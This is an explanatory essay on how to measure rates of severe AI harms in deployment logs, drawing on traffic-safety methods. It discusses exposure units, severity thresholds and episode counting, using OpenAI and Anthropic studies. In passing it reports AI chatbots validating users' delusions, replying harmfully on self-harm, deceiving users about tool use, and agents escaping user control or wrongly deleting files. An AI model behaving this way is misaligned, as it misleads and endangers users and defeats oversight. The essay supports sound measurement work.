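# Measuring rare severe harms in AI deployment logs per unit of exposure: lessons from connected-vehicle data

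## Counts, rates and what the two kinds of log record

A harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by the amount of activity in which they could have happened. Road-safety agencies, for example, publish deaths per mile driven every year. Because most new cars now transmit their position and speed, researchers can also measure how often drivers do something dangerous without crashing. Companies that run AI chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software) hold similar logs, and some have begun to publish how often harmful behaviour appears in them. The worst harms are rare, the logs are enormous, and both kinds of log miss much of what happens. Traffic researchers met these difficulties first, so their methods are a natural starting point, although a chatbot reply is not equivalent to a mile driven as a unit of activity.

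### Why a count needs a denominator

A count is the number of events, with no adjustment for exposure. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, counted 39,007 traffic deaths in 2020 and 39,254 in 2024. Americans drove about 12% fewer miles in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, than in 2024, so the death rate was higher in 2020 despite the lower count. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2020 and 1.19 for 2024, a fall of about 11%. Similarly, Texas had more deaths than Mississippi in 2025 (3,775 against 639) but a lower rate (1.21 against 1.52).

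The miles in these figures are the exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which an event could have occurred. The unit of exposure is the piece of activity that serves as the denominator, here 100 million vehicle miles. A severe event is one occurrence of the harmful or dangerous behaviour that the analyst is counting, above a stated severity threshold. The rate follows:

rate = severe events ÷ exposure in which someone looked for them

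In 2025 there were 36,640 traffic deaths over roughly 3.32 trillion miles, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. The latest rate, from NHTSA's November 2026 press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for the first half of 2026, based on an estimated 16,750 deaths. The rate was 1.05 in the first half of 2025. Mileage rose by 0.8% between the two periods, so the rate fell slightly faster than the count.

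Even this rate depends on which deaths are counted and how the miles are estimated. NHTSA counts only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a trafficway. For the same six months, *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council (NSC), a safety non-profit, gives a rate of 1.12.

AI has plenty of counts. The AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of news reports about AI mishaps, recorded 362 incidents in 2025 against 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which puts the 2023 figure at 149, treats the rising curve as a sign that safety assurance is falling behind deployment. The counts cannot bear that reading by themselves. As Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out, a doubling of reported harms could mean that systems fail more often, that reporting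 or detection has improved, or simply that people use AI twice as much. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* separates the same influences, and one can write them as a product:

reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms that reach the database

Only the left-hand side is public. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth (*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, 2026) that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny, which changes the last factor.

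The most direct attempt to supply the missing denominator is *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which builds an AI counterpart to deaths per vehicle mile. It combines news-reported incidents, lawsuits and companies' own enforcement figures into one index, and user numbers, message volumes, computation and business spending into another. Incidents grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025 and usage by about 350%, so the ratio fell by more than 80%. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents and has an obvious interest in whether the risk is falling, but the paper is open about its weak points. The main one is serious, because a fall in reporting would look the same as a fall in harm. News-reported incidents involving generative AI roughly doubled over the period while the usage index rose about nineteenfold, so reported incidents per unit of use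 fell by about 90%. Harm per unit of use fell by the same amount if journalists reported a steady share of harms, but it did not fall at all if that share dropped to a tenth of its 2023 level. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting has grown as AI has become routine.

Their one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller change. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by about an eighth. Moderation figures also rise when a company invests in finding violations. It seems safe to conclude that AI use has grown faster than reported incidents, but we can't tell from these data whether a given amount of use now does less harm.

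California requires operators of self-driving cars to report incidents, which gives researchers a rare chance to check an incident database against a more reliable source. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues tried to infer from the AI Incident Database alone which phase of a six-phase life cycle self-driving incidents had reached, then compared the results with those from the mandatory reports. Agreement was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

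Newer collections also lack a denominator. *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project, logged more than 300 cases of AI systems escaping their users' control in July 2026, almost double June's total. The Observatory draws its cases from users' posts on X, so nobody can estimate the change in risk without knowing how many agent tasks people ran each month and how readily they posted about the bad ones. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, states that none of its counts estimates incidence or prevalence, and notes that people seldom report controls that worked. Deployment logs are valuable because they record uneventful activity as well as harmful activity, which provides the denominator.

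### What a connected vehicle records

Ali, Feierabend and colleagues (2025) write in *Extracting Insights from Large-Scale Telematics Data for ITS Applications* that more than 90% of new cars sold in the United States have some manufacturer-installed data service. They processed a log that the Virginia Department of Transportation had bought from an aggregator, a firm that pools several manufacturers' feeds. The log covers 24 weeks of driving spread over the year from August 2021, with about 121 million trips and 1.4 billion miles.

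Most of the log consists of trajectory points, which are timed records of a vehicle's position and speed. In Virginia, each point also includes the vehicle's heading, its ignition status and an identifier shared by all points from the same trip. Each vehicle sends a point every three seconds on average, and the log holds 59 billion of them. Software matches each point to a road segment, a stretch of road with its own identifier, so that researchers can summarise how many vehicles crossed it and at what speeds.

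A second file records hard braking, automatic emergency braking, seat-belt use, wiper use and turn signals as events, each with a time, a place and a trip identifier. A car at 60 miles per hour covers 264 feet between two trajectory points, so a short, sharp brake can fall between them, and researchers need the event file to see it. Hard braking is useful mainly as a surrogate event, meaning one that stands in for a harm the log does not record, such as a crash.

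In the Virginia data, dividing the hard-braking events in one file by the miles in the other would give a badly misleading rate. Only 7.42 million trips, about 6% of those with movement data, appear in both files, so the events and the miles would come mostly from different trips. An analyst could restrict both counts to the shared trips, but the rate would then describe only the vehicles that happen to send both streams.

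The Virginia data have gaps that processing cannot fill. They carry no vehicle identifier, so researchers cannot link one driver's trips or tell whether a hundred hard brakes came from a hundred drivers or from one. They also omit make and vehicle type. Connected vehicles are mostly newer cars, so the data leave out much of the older fleet and its drivers. The mix of vehicles may also change without notice. Trips and mileage jumped around June 2022, and Ali and colleagues could not tell whether people had driven more or the aggregator had added manufacturers. What counts as one trip depends partly on how manufacturers assign identifiers, and their rules may differ. The researchers discarded about 5 million recorded trips that were shorter than 100 metres or longer than a day, most of which had only one or two data points.

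### What an AI deployment log records

A chatbot's log is mostly text. Its basic unit is the turn, which is one reply by the model and the message that prompted it. Turns make up conversations, and conversations belong to accounts. With account records, a developer can also count user-weeks, each of which is one user active in a given week. Agents leave longer logs, because an agent may search the web, edit files and run programs for hours after a single request. Each such action is a tool call, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that a single agent task can involve hundreds of them.

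A car's own systems record when it brakes hard. Chat logs have no comparable record of harmful replies, and no team of people could read millions of conversations, so developers use a model or classifier, called a grader, to label whether each logged interaction contains a severe event. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public account of this process. It describes an OpenAI study of production data that aimed to forecast how often a new model would misbehave once released. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Graders checked the final reply in each excerpt for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use, and the researchers reported the results per 100,000 turns.

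Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (the interface through which other companies build on the models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, and conversations with file attachments, which the processing software could not handle. They say their estimates best represent "this filtered slice of production traffic". OpenAI examined agent work separately, using 120,000 tasks, but these came from its own employees, who are not typical users.

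OpenAI also stripped account-linked identifiers before the analysis to protect privacy, so its researchers, much like Virginia's, could not tell whether ten bad replies had reached ten people or one. Chat logs usually end with the conversation, so if a model gives dangerous medical advice, the log contains the advice but rarely any sign of whether the person took it.

A rate therefore describes only what was logged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a log covers 60% of a company's traffic and shows 10 severe events per 100,000 turns. If the other 40% runs at the same rate, the overall figure is also 10. If it runs at 40 per 100,000, the overall figure is 22. Nobody can tell from the log which is true. The missing traffic is not a random sample either, because coding agents, business use and conversations about uploaded documents differ from ordinary chat, much as an old pickup differs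 from a new saloon with automatic braking. A careful publisher states the coverage next to the rate, so that readers do not apply the rate to traffic that nobody examined.

### The remaining terms and the order of the steps

A small made-up log illustrates the other terms. It has 1,000 conversations and 10,000 turns, and 12 of the turns are severe events, all in just 5 conversations. The rate is 12 per 10,000 turns, or 12 per 1,000 conversations. The at-least-one share, the share of units that contain one or more severe events, is 5 in 1,000 conversations, or 0.5%. It is lower than the rate per conversation because of clustering, the tendency of events to concentrate in a few roads, drivers, users or conversations. If the events concern self-harm and only 50 conversations touch on that subject, those 50 are the opportunities, the units of exposure in which the event was possible, and 10%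 of them contained a severe event. On the road, the opportunities for speeding are driving in free-flowing traffic, since nobody can speed in a jam. If a grader flags 9 of the 12 severe turns and leaves 99% of the harmless ones unflagged, its sensitivity, the share of true events it flags, is 75%, and its specificity, the share of harmless items it leaves unflagged, is 99%.

The measurement has six steps. The first is to define the severe event, including how severe it must be and how to tell one event from two. The second is to choose the unit of exposure, which can change the apparent size of a risk and sometimes the ranking of two systems. The third is to interpret any figures that developers or road agencies have published as at-least-one shares, which are easy to mistake for rates. The fourth is to correct the count for events the grader missed and harmless items it flagged. The fifth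 is to estimate the rate and its uncertainty when the log contains only a handful of events or none. The sixth is to compare the rate with that of another model, period or system, which makes sense only after the other five steps.

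## Deciding what counts as one severe event

Before counting severe events, an analyst has to decide how bad the behaviour must be, whose behaviour it is, and when several bad moments make up one event. These choices can change the count from a single log more than tenfold and can reverse the ranking of two harms.

### Where to set the threshold

One way to set a threshold is to borrow it from the law. Under the Code of Virginia's *Exceeding speed limit* section, driving 20 mph or more over the limit, or above 85 mph whatever the limit, is reckless driving. Feng, Park and Mondschein (2026), in *Analyzing Residential Speeding Using Connected Vehicle Data*, used the 20 mph rule to study residential streets around Charlottesville with 14 days of trajectory points from April 2022. They called this reckless speeding and added a lower category of their own, aggressive speeding, which starts at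 10 mph over the limit.

The choice of threshold matters even on the worst streets. Drivers exceeded the lower threshold at 95% of trajectory points on one street and 94% on another, so the two look almost equally bad. At the higher threshold, the figures are 91% for the first street and 44% for the second.

A legal threshold has the advantage that the analyst did not choose it to suit the results, but legislatures can change it. The Virginia General Assembly's *Reckless driving; raises threshold for speeding* (2020) raised the absolute speed threshold for reckless driving from 80 to 85 mph. Someone driving at 83 mph on a road with a 70 mph limit was driving recklessly under the old law but not under the new one. A count based on the statute would therefore have fallen even if nobody had slowed down, so an analyst comparing years should apply one version of the rule to all of them.

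A threshold of "20 mph over the limit" also requires knowing the limit. The map that Feng and colleagues used had no speed limit for about 97% of the streets they analysed, so they assumed 25 mph, Virginia's statutory residential limit. If a street's true limit was 35 mph, they would have counted a car at 45 mph as reckless when it was only 10 mph over. They checked the 11 worst streets by hand and found that only three met other residential roads. The rest often joined faster main roads, so some of the drivers counted as reckless there may have been slow to brake after turning off.

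The law sets no limit on how hard a driver may brake, so researchers who study braking use a physical measure. *The Harsh Truth* (La Grotteria, Santi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.4 million episodes of harsh braking and acceleration in Milan over six weeks of 2023, using data from the telematics branch of Unipol, an Italian insurer. It sorted them into four severity classes: 3.5 to 4.5 metres per second squared, 4.5 to 5.5, 5.5 to 7, and above 7. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared loses about 25 km/h every second. According to the paper, other researchers routinely treat 1.5 to 2 metres per second squared as risky. Even the lowest Milan class starts well above that, so a "harsh event" in this study is a more extreme manoeuvre than in much of the literature.

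The Milan vehicles carried two kinds of device. One measures acceleration directly with an accelerometer, and the other estimates it from the change in satellite-measured speed over one second. The researchers mapped both onto the same four classes, but the two devices could still class the same manoeuvre differently. If a driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared for 0.4 seconds and then at 2 for 0.6 seconds, an accelerometer that registers the peak would put the manoeuvre in the top class. The car loses only 4.4 metres per second over the full second, so the satellite-based device would put it in the lowest. La Grotteria and colleagues did not repeat their analysis with one type of device, and they acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the pattern on their map reflects where each type is common. An AI developer that replaces its grader halfway through a series of measurements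 has a similar problem, because "severe" may cover different replies before and after the change.

### What a plain count misses

Even with a well-measured threshold, a plain count gives equal weight to everything beyond it. Lee, Badescu and Lin (2026) show how misleading this can be in *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency–Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment*. They used a public dataset in which six drivers followed set routes near Madrid, driving normally on some trips, aggressively on some, and as if drowsy on others. They pooled the acceleration readings from one driver's three motorway trips, found the 0.5% with the hardest braking, and divided those into three layers.

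| Trip | Mildest layer (hardest 0.5%, outside the hardest 0.1%) | Middle layer (hardest 0.1%, outside the hardest 0.05%) | Deepest layer (hardest 0.05%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 41 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Drowsy | 21 | 3 | 7 | 31 |
| Aggressive | 39 | 10 | 6 | 55 |

The drowsy trip has ten readings in the two deeper layers and the normal trip has none, although the normal trip looks more dangerous if we compare only the totals.

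The index that Lee and colleagues propose gives more weight to rarer layers. In the fitted version, a reading in the deepest braking layer counts about 200 times as much as one in the shallowest. They tested how well it separated normal trips from aggressive and drowsy ones, using all 40 trips in the dataset. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of risky trips caught and the share of normal trips cleared. It was 72.6% with total counts, 75.0% with separate counts for each layer, and 88.2% once they added the severity weights. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the dataset is small, the drivers were acting, and the researchers chose how steeply the weights rise by maximising balanced accuracy on these same trips.

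This method is also difficult to carry over to AI because the index treats severity as rarity. A manoeuvre gets a high weight because few readings in the pool were as extreme. That is reasonable for braking, where the most extreme readings are plausibly the dangerous ones. But a chatbot's rarest replies may be harmless oddities, and a common reply may be harmful, so an AI developer has to judge the harm directly.

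The Milan researchers also combined their classes into a score, using weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. One event in the worst class therefore counts as much as four in the mildest, whereas the ratio in the index is about 200. Neither team derived its weights from injuries or crashes, and I see no basis in either study for preferring one ratio to the other.

 Publishing the count at each level avoids the problem, since readers can then apply whatever weights they think right.

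### Severity levels in Claude conversations

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which graded the severity of "disempowerment" in a sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with its Claude chatbot from 12 to 19 December 2025. The study divides disempowerment into three kinds. In reality distortion, a person's beliefs become less accurate. In value judgement distortion, their judgements of right and wrong drift away from their own values. In action distortion, they act in ways that don't fit those values.

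One model screened out irrelevant conversations, then a second rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. For reality distortion, "none" means Claude gave accurate information and corrected misunderstandings. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, and validating a questionable belief is moderate. A case is severe if Claude confirmed a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or supplied fabricated information.

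A transcript rarely shows what someone came to believe afterwards, and it usually doesn't show their values either. The researchers therefore measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead someone towards distorted beliefs, judgements or actions. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their own health, which creates the potential for disempowerment, but the patient is disempowered only if the doctor departs from what the patient considers to be in their interest. Severe potential is therefore a surrogate event, like hard braking. (The researchers searched separately for signs that users had adopted false beliefs or regretted their actions, and found them less often.)

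The approximate rates, from Anthropic's summary of the study, are as follows.

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the sample. Including mild and moderate cases raises the rate to about 1 in 46, which is 28 times the severe rate. The rate of reality distortion potential could therefore be accurately reported as "about 2%" or "less than 0.1%", depending on the severity threshold.

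The order of the three kinds also depends on the threshold. Action distortion is the most common at the mild and moderate levels and the rarest at the severe level. This may partly reflect how people use Claude, but the definitions also differ. A single reply can make reality distortion severe if it validates an extremely implausible belief when the stakes are very high. For action distortion, the grader's instructions describe severe cases mainly as ones where the user hands over decisions across many parts of life, often over 40 messages or more. Because "severe" is defined differently for each kind, readers can't tell from the table which kind of serious harm is most common.

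Short descriptions of a level can also mislead. Anthropic's summary illustrates severe reality distortion with Claude confirming, without caveats, a user's belief that they have a rare disease. But Sharma and colleagues' full instructions to the grader list as moderate a fairly similar case, in which the AI repeatedly and confidently supports a user's self-diagnosis of ADHD. Under the instructions, neither knowing role-play nor failures such as incorrect code count as reality distortion, which a reader could not guess from the level names. Because the researchers published these instructions, other developers can apply the same definitions to their own logs.

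### Whose behaviour the event describes

When a user writes that they intend to kill themselves, the conversation contains a hazard. If the chatbot then encourages them, the model has failed. A developer could file both under "self-harm", but the rate of suicidal messages doesn't measure how well the model responds to them.

Suppose two chatbots each handle a million conversations, and 3,000 of each chatbot's conversations include a message that signals suicidal intent. The first chatbot replies harmfully in 3 of those conversations and the second in 300. The rate of suicidal messages is 0.3% for both, but the second chatbot's rate of harmful replies is 100 times higher. The rate of suicidal messages could also rise over time while a chatbot's replies were improving, if people came to trust it and confided in it more.

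Sharma and colleagues score the user's situation separately, as "vulnerability". About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, which covers acute crises and imminent safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts. Severe vulnerability was more than four times as common as severe reality distortion potential. A person in crisis who receives good help counts as severely vulnerable but does not add to the count for reality distortion. Vulnerability is still worth tracking, because disempowerment potential was more common when users were more vulnerable. But vulnerability rose over 2025 in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, and the researchers could not tell why. Users may have been struggling more, disclosing more, or different people from those who had given ratings before, and none of these explanations involves a change in Claude's replies.

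Hard braking has the same ambiguity. A driver who brakes for a child running into the road has driven well but can leave the same record as one who looks up late from a phone, and the Milan counts include both.

In practice, it is hard to separate the user's behavior from the model's. The grader's instructions for value judgement distortion allow a mild rating when a user keeps pressing for a verdict on something trivial, "even if the AI responds appropriately". One example is a user who asks eight times which car to buy. Some of the 1 in 70 conversations rated mild may therefore contain no mistake by Claude. The definition of the severe level also mostly describes the user, who "systematically outsources moral judgment".

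Reality distortion comes closer to measuring model failure, because its levels mainly describe what the AI asserts. But the grader also considers whether the user pushed back, so the same reply can receive different ratings. This makes sense in a study of interactions, particularly as Anthropic concludes that users mostly give up their judgement voluntarily while Claude goes along with it. It is less useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new model behaves better than the old one. For that purpose, the label should depend on the model's reply, as it did in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT traffic. A developer who labels the user's message and the model's reply separately can report a rate for each.

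### When repeated signs are one event

Feng and colleagues counted individual trajectory points, which each car sends every three seconds. At 45 mph, a car takes about 43 seconds to travel the average street in their data, which is about 860 metres long, so one driver can produce about 14 reckless points on one street. The street with the highest share of reckless points had only 100 points in total. If it was of average length, about eight passing cars could have produced them all. The share of reckless points is a fair measure of how much driving time on a street involved speeding, but it doesn't show how many times somebody sped.

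Other researchers group the readings into episodes. *Using Naturalistic Driving Data to Develop a Typology of Speeding Episodes* uses GPS speeds recorded every second for 88 Seattle drivers, and defines an episode as a continuous period at least 10 mph over the limit. Counting each reading separately would have turned a one-minute episode into 60 events. More than half of the drivers averaged less than one episode per trip. *Using SHRP2 naturalistic driving data to examine driver speeding behavior* applies a similar approach to trips by 2,910 drivers, and also identifies periods of free-flowing traffic as opportunities to speed.

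An episode rule also needs a minimum duration, or a single faulty GPS reading will count as an episode. It must specify how long the driver has to stay below the threshold before a new episode can begin. If any brief dip is enough, a driver hovering around the threshold will produce several episodes within a minute.

Grouping also affects how to interpret the drowsy trip described earlier. The phone recorded ten readings per second, so the seven readings in the deepest layer could all come from one hard brake lasting 0.7 seconds. The normal trip's 41 milder readings could come from a few longer, gentler brakes. The drowsy trip still contains harder braking than the normal one, but the table doesn't show how many times the driver braked hard. Lee and colleagues suggest grouping nearby readings into episodes as a next step.

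The same problem arises with conversations. Suppose that in a log of 1,000 conversations, a chatbot endorsed a user's delusion in 12 turns spread over three conversations.

| Conversation | Harmful turns | Number of harmful turns | Unbroken runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 to 11 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 2, 3 and 9 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 12 | 4 |

The log contains 12 events if each harmful turn counts as one, and 3 if each harmful conversation does. Counting each unbroken run of harmful turns gives 4, because the chatbot in conversation B stopped producing harmful turns and then started again.

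Suppose the developer updates the model, and the next 1,000 conversations, with the same total number of turns, include six with one harmful turn each. The number of harmful turns has fallen from 12 to 6, but the number of harmful conversations has risen from 3 to 6, because the new model produces harm in more conversations but stops after one turn. A developer who published only one of these counts could present the update as a clear improvement or a clear setback, depending on which one it chose.

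Whether to count turns or conversations depends on the purpose. A chatbot's earlier replies are part of the text it responds to, so the eight turns in conversation A are probably more like one continuing failure than eight separate ones. Counting conversations or runs is therefore more useful for estimating how often a model starts to go wrong, while counting turns is more useful for estimating how much harmful material users received.

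Sharma and colleagues count instances within a conversation to help grade its severity, but their published figures count conversations. Their grader treats several related statements in one message as one instance, and does the same for an exchange in which the user asks, the AI answers and the user accepts. One or more instances in every five to ten messages counts as a high density, which generally raises the severity. In one group of severe cases, Claude validated stories of persecution over roughly 30 to 50 or more exchanges. Each of those conversations adds one to the total, as would a conversation with a single severely harmful reply, so readers cannot work out from the 0.076% how many harmful replies Claude gave.

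Rating whole conversations does capture harms that no single turn would reveal. Under the same instructions, a sustained pattern of mild distortions can raise a conversation's rating to moderate. A grader that rated each turn alone would find only mild replies and count no moderate event. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its safeguards, which work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time.

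A single conversation can be too small a unit for counting severe events. The researchers analysed each conversation in isolation, so if a user brought the same delusion to Claude in five conversations, they could count five severe events, although a psychiatrist would probably see one continuing episode.

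## Choosing the unit of exposure

*Older drivers*, a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reports that drivers in their 70s have fewer fatal crashes per person than middle-aged drivers, but that fatal crashes per mile start to climb at about age 70. The rate per person is lower because older people drive less. It would matter more to an insurer that sells cover by the year, while the rate per mile would matter more to someone wondering whether a 75-year-old parent should drive 300 miles. An AI developer that has settled what counts as a severe event must also choose a unit of exposure, and has even more units to choose from.

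### What each unit measures

Distance is the traditional unit for road deaths, and it suits comparisons between ways of travelling the same route. Time is better for behaviour that a driver can keep up, such as holding a phone, because a driver can do it for as long in an hour of slow traffic as in an hour on a motorway. Trips suit decisions about whether to travel at all. For junctions, road agencies often use traffic volume (the number of vehicles that pass a point in a day), because a junction is too short for a rate per mile to mean much. Counting opportunities isolates how people behave when they have the chance to do something dangerous.

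The table below lists the main units of exposure for AI logs. For each unit, the last column gives a change that would alter the harm rate even if the model handled every request as safely as before.

| Unit | Question the rate answers | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | How often is a reply harmful? | Users spread one request over several messages |
| Tokens (pieces of text, each about three-quarters of an English word) | How much harm comes with a given amount of text? | Replies get longer |
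| Conversations | How much harm does one conversation bring? | The app starts new conversations more or less often |
| User-weeks | How much harm does a person meet in a week of use? | People use the product more |
| Agent tasks | How risky is it to hand over one job? | People hand over bigger jobs |
| Tool calls | How often does a single action do harm? | The agent splits its work into smaller actions |
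| Hours of autonomous work | How many events should an operator expect while an agent runs unattended? | The agent works faster |

The choice of unit can have a large effect on the measured rate. If a new model writes replies twice as long as the old one and produces just as many harmful replies, its rate per million tokens halves, although users are no safer. If an agent finishes a job in one hour that took its predecessor four, and makes the same number of mistakes, its rate per hour is four times higher. A customer comparing the two agents should look at the rate per job. A manager deciding how many people should monitor the agent needs the rate per hour, because it determines how many incidents occur in a shift.

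Turns are also hard to compare between typed and spoken conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial with 981 participants, measured use in minutes for this reason. People may put several questions into one typed message but ask them one at a time when speaking. A voice product could therefore have a lower rate of harm per turn only because its users take more turns to cover the same material.

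In the same trial, conversation time per user-week varied widely. Participants averaged about 5 minutes a day, but the lightest user averaged 1 minute and the heaviest nearly 28. A user-week therefore meant about 7 minutes of conversation for the lightest user and more than three hours for the heaviest.

Trips vary just as widely in length. In the Virginia log, Ali and colleagues found a median trip of 3.3 miles, and 90 per cent of trips were no longer than 26.7 miles. The longest tenth of trips made up more than half of the total mileage. A rate per mile therefore gives most of its weight to long trips, while a rate per trip counts all trips equally.

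If manufacturers stopped sending data from trips of 3.3 miles or less, the log would lose half its trips but less than a tenth of its mileage, because even the trips of up to 5 miles supply just over 100 million of the 1.4 billion miles. If the missing trips had contained few hard brakes, the rate of hard braking would nearly double per trip but hardly change per mile.

Researchers who sample chatbot logs also have to decide how much weight to give each user. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses two samples of messages from the same group of about 130,000 users. One represents people in proportion to the number of messages they send, and the other includes at most six messages from each person. The first is the natural basis for a rate per message, but it mostly reflects heavy users, so it could be a poor guide to what a typical person encounters.

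### How two chatbots can swap places

Two hypothetical products each produce 3 million turns in a month. One is an assistant that people use for quick answers, with 3 turns per conversation. The other is a companion chatbot, with 30 turns per conversation. The severe event is a harmful reply to someone who has brought up self-harm.

| | Assistant | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 60 | 30 |
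| Turns | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| User-weeks | 250,000 | 30,000 |
| Conversations about self-harm | 600 | 3,000 |
| **Rate per million turns** | 20 | 10 |
| **Rate per million conversations** | 60 | 300 |
| **Rate per 100,000 user-weeks** | 24 | 100 |
| **Rate per 100 conversations about self-harm** | 10 | 1 |

The companion looks twice as safe as the assistant per turn, but five times as dangerous per conversation and about four times as dangerous per user-week. Its user-week rate is higher because its users talk to it so much and often bring up self-harm. But for every 100 conversations in which self-harm comes up, the companion gives one harmful reply, compared with the assistant's ten.

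A parent choosing between the products would reasonably compare rates per user-week, which account for how people use each one. An engineer deciding which model needs more work on self-harm should use the last row and start with the assistant. A single published rate per turn would not give either of them what they need. If each company also published the totals in the upper half of the table, readers could calculate the other rates.

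### Counting only the opportunities

The last row of that table follows a practice from research on speeding. For *Motivations for Speeding, Volume II*, Richard, Campbell and colleagues (2013) recorded the speeds of 164 drivers around Seattle and in part of Texas once a second for three to four weeks. They wanted to compare how much different people sped, and counting time in traffic jams would "dilute" a driver's speeding with time that reveals nothing about their choices. Jams also get more weight when driving is measured by time rather than distance, because a car in a jam takes longer to cover the same ground.

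The researchers therefore removed driving well below the speed limit. In one stage, they divided trips into 30-second blocks and discarded any block in which the car spent more than 15% of the time travelling more than 5 mph below the limit. This removed 43% of the usable blocks in Seattle and 51% in Texas. The effect on the results is easy to calculate from their counts of blocks with driving at 10 to 20 mph over the limit.

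| | Seattle | Texas | Seattle ÷ Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding blocks as a share of all usable blocks | 5.4% | 1.9% | 2.9 |
| Speeding blocks as a share of free-flow blocks | 9.6% | 3.9% | 2.5 |

Restricting the denominator roughly doubles both rates. It also narrows the gap between the two places, because the Texas drivers spent less of their time at speeds where speeding was possible.

*Analysis of SHRP2 Speeding Data* (Richard, Lee and colleagues, 2020), a later and much larger study, turned this into a formal unit and applied it to 203,831 trips in six states. It defined a free-flow episode as at least 30 seconds of driving no slower than 5 mph below the limit. A speeding episode had to fall within a free-flow episode and last at least 6 seconds at 10 mph or more over the limit. The main analysis kept only speeding episodes that reached 15 mph over the limit and dropped those close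 to a change in the limit. The remaining episodes took up about 2.5% of free-flow time.

The measure can both overcount and undercount opportunities to speed. The researchers could not tell whether there was a car in front, so a driver boxed in by traffic moving at the speed limit still counts as having an opportunity. They also inferred opportunity from the driver's own speed, so someone who chooses to drive at 40 mph on an empty road with a 50 mph limit counts as having none, and some of the most careful driving is left out of the denominator. The group of drivers who never sped in the sample also had fewer trips and less free-flow driving than the others, so they may be unusually careful, or they may have had few chances to speed.

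The opportunity counted must also match the event. Reagan, Monfort and Cicchino (2026), in *Predicting cellphone manipulation based on magnitude of speeding*, studied how often drivers handled their phones in 593,454 American trips. They wanted to know whether people who speed also use their phones, so they applied the free-flow rule and excluded slower driving. Drivers handled their phones during about 1.8% of free-flow time on motorways and similar roads. That figure leaves out queues and red lights, where a driver cannot speed but can easily pick up a phone. Earlier studies that included slow and stopped traffic found that drivers tend to keep their phone use to lower speeds. A measure of all phone use on the road would therefore need to include time in slow and stopped traffic.

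For a chatbot, the equivalent rate is the number of harmful replies divided by the number of conversations in which the risk arose. It is one of two factors in the overall rate:

harmful replies per conversation = share of conversations in which the risk arises × harmful replies per such conversation

If a celebrity's suicide doubled the share of conversations about suicide for a week, the overall rate of harm would double even though the model responded as before. The rate of harm per conversation about suicide would stay the same. For an agent, the opportunities for wrongly deleting files are the tasks in which it has permission to delete them, and including other tasks would make any agent look safer.

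*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a change in a rate of this kind. OpenAI estimates from real traffic that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in difficult conversations about mental health. It did not publish the rates before and after the update, so the share of such replies could have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 0.2% to 0.07%. In a separate set of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%. But OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

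The circularity in the speeding studies can also affect conversations. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever someone sounds low may prevent them from mentioning suicide, and the conversation will then never enter the denominator. A warmer chatbot may draw out more disclosures and so create more opportunities. Using only the user's messages to decide whether the risk arose reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the model's earlier replies influence what users write next. Developers should therefore publish the number of opportunities along with the rate, so that readers can see whether that number has changed.

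### When twice the exposure does not bring twice the harm

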